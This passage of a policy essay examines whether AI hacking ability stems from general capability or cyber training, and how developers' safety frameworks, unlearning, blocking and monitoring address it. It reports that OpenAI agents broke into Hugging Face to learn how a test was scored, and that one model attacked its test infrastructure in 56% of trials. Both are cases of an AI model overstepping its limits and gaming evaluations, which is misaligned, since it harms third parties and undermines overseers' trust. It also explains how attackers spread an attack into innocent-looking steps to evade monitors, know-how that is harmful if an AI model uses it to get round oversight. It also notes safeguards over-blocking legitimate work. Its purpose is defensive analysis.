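Here g_i is the model's general ability, and λ_j, the *loading*, measures how strongly scores on benchmark *j* depend on it. The last term, s_ij, covers everything specific to that model on that benchmark, including luck. If all scores are on a standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. A programming benchmark with a loading of 0.9 and a hacking benchmark with a loading of 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72. General ability would account for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in hacking scores, and specific skills and chance would account for the other 36%.

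Epoch's index and Anthropic's version of it use a related method from educational testing, called item response theory. In its usual form, the expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))),

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. The calculation gives every model a single θ whether or not a single ability exists, much as one can always compute an average. An index of this kind is a convenient summary, but it would be circular to use it as evidence that general ability is real. The same is true of Epoch's cyber index, which combines results on skills that may well be partly separate.

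High correlations between benchmarks would not show whether attack ability comes from general ability or from cyber training either, because nearly all abilities of AI models have improved over the same period. Suppose that release date accounts for 90% of the variation in both hacking and programming scores, and that the remaining variation in hacking scores is unrelated to the remaining variation in programming scores. The correlation between the two scores would be 0.9 across all models but zero among models released in the same month.

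Shared skills can also look like a general ability. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, independent abilities could produce the pattern Spearman had found. Imagine 100 unrelated skills, such as reading error messages or keeping good notes, and tests that each draw on a random 50 of them. Two such tests have 25 skills in common on average, so the correlation between their scores would be about 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a general factor even though the skills are unrelated. Hacking and programming share many such skills.

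A factor also describes only existing models. The large developers train their models on a wide range of tasks because they want to sell them for many uses. If every athlete trained for the decathlon, sprinting and javelin ability would be closely correlated, but a coach could still train someone only to sprint.

Comparing pairs of models is more informative than looking at correlations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have nearly the same general score, so if a single factor explained everything, their Firefox scores should differ only by chance. They differ by 36 percentage points, which is more than four times the standard error even if we count the five attempts at each of the 50 groups of flaws as one. Exploit writing therefore depends on something besides what the general index measures.

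To test the strict form of premise 4, researchers would need the reverse of Opus 5, a model that attacks networks well but is poor at most other things. If the reinforcement learning explanation is right, someone could build one, or at least much smaller models could match Mythos Preview at attack after similar practice. There is a hint of this in recognising flaws, the easiest part of the work. Epoch reports that, according to the security startup AISLE, even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw takes much less planning than breaking into a network, so small models could do it long before they could carry out an attack.

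## How safety rules and safeguards treat knowledge and autonomy

AI companies must decide which abilities are dangerous before they can protect against them. If attack ability comes partly from general skill at programming and planning, as the results for Opus 5 suggest, a protection designed for dangerous knowledge may not cover it, or may hinder a lot of ordinary work. The largest developers publish their decisions in safety frameworks, which define levels of capability and the protections required at each level.

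### Google DeepMind's autonomy levels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built its *Frontier Safety Framework* around *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Three of the levels in Version 1.0 (2024) are relevant to autonomous attacks. The company dropped one and reworded the other two in Version 2.0 (2025), then merged those two in Version 3.0 (2025). It kept the merged level's wording in Version 3.1 (2026).

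| Version | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Autonomy | Acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself |
| 1.0 | Cyber autonomy | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations |
| 1.0 | Cyber enablement | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Cyber autonomy | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations, for example by automating them |
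| 2.0 | Cyber uplift | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold |
| 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025 and April 2026) | Cyber uplift | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Google DeepMind's 2024 Autonomy level explicitly based a misuse argument on general capability. It described the risk as misuse of models capable of "flexible action/tool use over long time horizons and across many domains", and the company thought that such a model's adaptability would make it harmful in many ways. From version 2.0 of its framework on, the company addressed general reasoning ability mainly as part of the risk that a model might itself undermine human control.

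Google DeepMind based its cyber autonomy level on the cost of attacks. It noted in 2024 that people with limited expertise could already attack weakly defended organisations, so a model that automated such attacks would mainly make them cheaper and more numerous. The uplift formula can miss this kind of harm because it measures the change in an attacker's chance of success per attempt. Suppose a criminal group makes 100 attempts a month by hand and succeeds at 5% of them. With agents, it makes 10,000 attempts a month and succeeds at 3%. Its uplift per attempt is minus 2 percentage points, but its victims rise from 5 to 300 a month.

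The 2025 wording can still cover this group, because it counts expected harm as well as the chance of success. But someone would have to classify a mass of small break-ins as "high impact" and judge their total harm severe. In autumn 2026, British officials reported fast, cheap attacks that exploited familiar weaknesses. These resemble the attacks described by the cyber autonomy level that Google DeepMind had removed a year earlier. The change log in version 3.1 doesn't explain the removal.

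The current version still covers general capability. Google DeepMind calls agency, tool use and reasoning "cross-cutting capabilities" that its assessors must consider for every risk. The framework also has a level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out their undermining human control. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI calls this definition "notably vague" and points out that it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

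### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) treated model autonomy, a general capability, as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI included it because autonomy would let people run "scaled misuse" that adapts to changes and evades attempts to stop it, and because a model would need autonomy to escape or improve itself.

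In OpenAI's 2023 cyber risk levels, the model takes over more of the planning and execution from a person at each level. At Medium, it saves a human operator time, for example by doubling the speed of key tasks. At High, it can carry out a complete operation if someone gives it a detailed strategy. At Critical, it needs only a high-level goal and devises the strategy itself. A model can also reach High or Critical through specialist skill rather than planning, by finding flaws and writing sufficiently good exploits without human help.

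OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) no longer mentions a detailed strategy. A model now reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The framework's biological threshold is much closer to the uplift formula, since it is based on how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021.

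OpenAI also divided up model autonomy. It kept self-improvement as a category with thresholds, but moved self-replication and *long-range autonomy* to a list of research topics because it did not think their threat models were mature enough. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions such as a cyberattack without human direction, therefore has no threshold of its own. But if a model reaches High in cybersecurity or another tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving.

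OpenAI continued to mention autonomy in its warnings. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company was concerned partly because models could work by themselves for longer, which would make brute-force attacks easier. As evidence, it cited a rise in capture-the-flag scores from 27% in August to 76% in November, but these scores are a poor measure of how long a model can keep an attack going.

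In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was. Most of the tests it described were of exploit writing. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, took control of a computer through a hardened browser, and combined several new flaws to take over a hardened operating system. These results support rating Astra Critical for its specialist skill. They don't show that it could plan a new kind of campaign from a high-level goal, but OpenAI did not need to show this because either capability is enough for the rating.

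The Hugging Face intrusion exposed a different weakness in OpenAI's rules, because the company had not been monitoring the model responsible. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher". It estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

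OpenAI already decides when a model needs monitoring during training by its general capability and whether it has tools, whatever the subject of the task. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.

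### Anthropic's policy and the European code

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The weapons thresholds are about expertise, such as whether a model can substitute for one of the few specialists able to design a new weapon.

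Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems combines "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" with heavy reliance on the system and extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic therefore treats a capable agent as more dangerous in some deployments than in others. The broader threshold for automated research covers systems that could replace or greatly accelerate top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, although for now Anthropic tests systems only on AI research.

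European law uses generality to decide which models to regulate. The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, names specific risks, including cyber offence and loss of control, and lists autonomous operation and long-range planning among the capabilities that can lead to them.

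OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the code, sets separate capability tiers for cyber offence and loss of control. The examples for the top cyber tier include adapting to hardened defences and running a long operation without human help. The top tier for loss of control requires a model "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects". The framework thus requires broad capability for the top loss-of-control tier but not for the top cyber tier, which matches the premises of the two arguments. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

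| Document | General capability as a danger in itself | General capability as an ingredient of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | No, left for later versions | Yes, as a separate Autonomy level |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Yes, through stealth, situational awareness and automated AI research | Only as something to consider when assessing each risk |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
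| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes for self-improvement; other forms of autonomy are research topics | Yes, but without a separate threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Yes, when combined with access and reliance | Mainly through automated research |
| EU code | Yes, under loss of control | Yes, among the sources of risk |

### Removing knowledge from a model

The most direct protection against dangerous knowledge is to keep it out of the model. Developers can filter documents about a dangerous subject out of the training data. They can also try *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge.

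Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning in *The WMDP Benchmark*, using multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. Their method disrupts how a model processes dangerous text but leaves its processing of ordinary text roughly unchanged. One small model's accuracy fell from 64% to 31% on the biology questions and from 44% to 28% on the cyber questions. Guessing would score 25%. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by only one point, but the method also removed introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which defenders need.

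In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) recovered most of a model's unlearned dangerous capabilities by training it on just ten unrelated examples.

Filtering training data has held up better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without documents related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such documents, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if it was supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

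This limitation is much more serious for an agent than for a chatbot. An agent that lacks a fact about a piece of software can read the manual, search for a published vulnerability or run an experiment. The better it is at finding information and learning from failure, the less a developer gains by removing facts. Filtering should work best where important knowledge is scarce and hard to rediscover, which may be true of parts of biology, and less well against routine cyberattacks, which rely on widely published weaknesses.

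Neither data filtering nor unlearning clearly applies to planning or error recovery. A developer can identify documents about a particular virus, but there is no comparable set of documents about noticing that a plan has failed. Models may learn this from programming, mathematics, stories and long practice tasks. Even if a developer could find and remove all of that material, the model would be a poor assistant for everyone. Unlearning has the same problem because the developer has to specify which abilities to damage and which to preserve, and an attacker's ability to recover from an error may be the same as a programmer's.

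A narrower approach might still work. If specialist steps such as writing difficult exploits need separate practice, developers could leave that practice out of training and keep general planning. An agent trained this way would be worse at attacking hard targets but might still breach weakly defended ones.

### Blocking requests and restricting access

Developers can also leave an ability in the model and control who uses it or what they use it for. *Blocking* stops certain requests no matter who makes them, while *restricting access* lets only certain people make certain requests.

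Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes how Fable 5, the public version, passes risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The subject of a request triggers the rerouting, but rerouting protects against misuse by giving the user a model that reasons less well, so it limits competence as well as knowledge.

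Blocking works well for dangerous knowledge because a request for it usually reveals its subject, but the individual steps of an attack may look innocent. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign exploited this by dividing its operation into tasks that resembled routine security work. A monitor has to examine a long series of actions to recognise such an attack, and the attacker can spread those actions over several conversations or accounts. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it has made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations.

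The length of an attack can also help the defender. Suppose a monitor recognises only 5% of malicious steps. It would usually miss a single dangerous answer, but if its chances at each step are independent, it would catch

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%

of 32-step attacks before they finish. A user who wants one piece of information needs to get past the safeguards only once, whereas an attacker who relies on an agent has to keep getting past them.

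False alarms accumulate in the same way. A monitor that wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps interrupts one harmless question in a hundred, but a harmless task with 200 steps has a 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% chance of finishing without interruption. That chance would be higher if the false alarms were concentrated in a few tasks. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may be able to review a paused action and continue, but tasks run through the API stop.

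Anthropic made a similar tradeoff with Fable 5. Dianne Penn, one of its product heads, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so the model might also reroute legitimate scientific and security work. Four months later, in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic said the safeguards on its general models blocked "most cyber work". It offered vetted security professionals three levels of access with less blocking, and said it was still trying to reduce false alarms for programmers trying to write secure code.

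A developer that restricts access does not have to judge every request, but it has to judge whom to let in, and a vetted organisation can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen account. Restricting access is also practical only for abilities that few people need. Anthropic can reserve advanced exploitation for security professionals and still sell a useful model to everyone else, but it could hardly do the same with planning and error recovery, because customers pay for agents that have these abilities.

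Training can also change what a capable agent does. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging about unauthorised actions, but a model that stays within the scope of its task must still refuse when a user orders an attack. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

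### The case for judging by outcome

A threshold for a dangerous ability can work without a theory of where the ability comes from. If a model can break into hardened systems, its developer should protect against that whether the model relied on stored knowledge, good planning or a scaffold. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to it without having to settle whether its skill came from general improvement or cyber training.

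In 2023, OpenAI gave practical reasons for treating domains separately. Abilities may improve at different rates in different domains, so the company wanted any single category to be enough to trigger its rules. Specialists can design better tests for their own field. A protection aimed at one field may also make broader, more disruptive measures unnecessary. These reasons hold even if planning is completely general. A threshold for general capability alone would restrict many harmless models, and it could miss a specialised attack system that is poor at everything else.

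I think this argument is right for deciding whether a model is dangerous in an attacker's hands, but the outcome is difficult to choose and predict. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its governance framework sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the harm must come from "a single incident". Two thousand automated break-ins that each cost $1 million would do $2 billion of damage, which would meet that threshold if they counted as one incident but not if they counted as two thousand.

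Expected harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people try to misuse it and how well their targets defend themselves. A developer cannot measure these in a test before release, so it has to test the model's abilities and estimate harm from the results. For autonomous attack, it needs to test planning, recovery and adaptation inside networks, with a good scaffold and enough time. A test of security knowledge or short puzzles could place a model below the threshold even though it can already carry out a long intrusion.

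A developer also cannot set a domain threshold for a danger it has not thought of. OpenAI had a cyber threshold when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it had not expected them to organise an attack to learn how a test was scored. A broad rule, such as monitoring every sufficiently capable model that has tools, can catch behaviour that nobody foresaw. But it burdens every monitored task, including harmless ones, which is a good reason to keep using domain thresholds to decide when to impose stricter limits.
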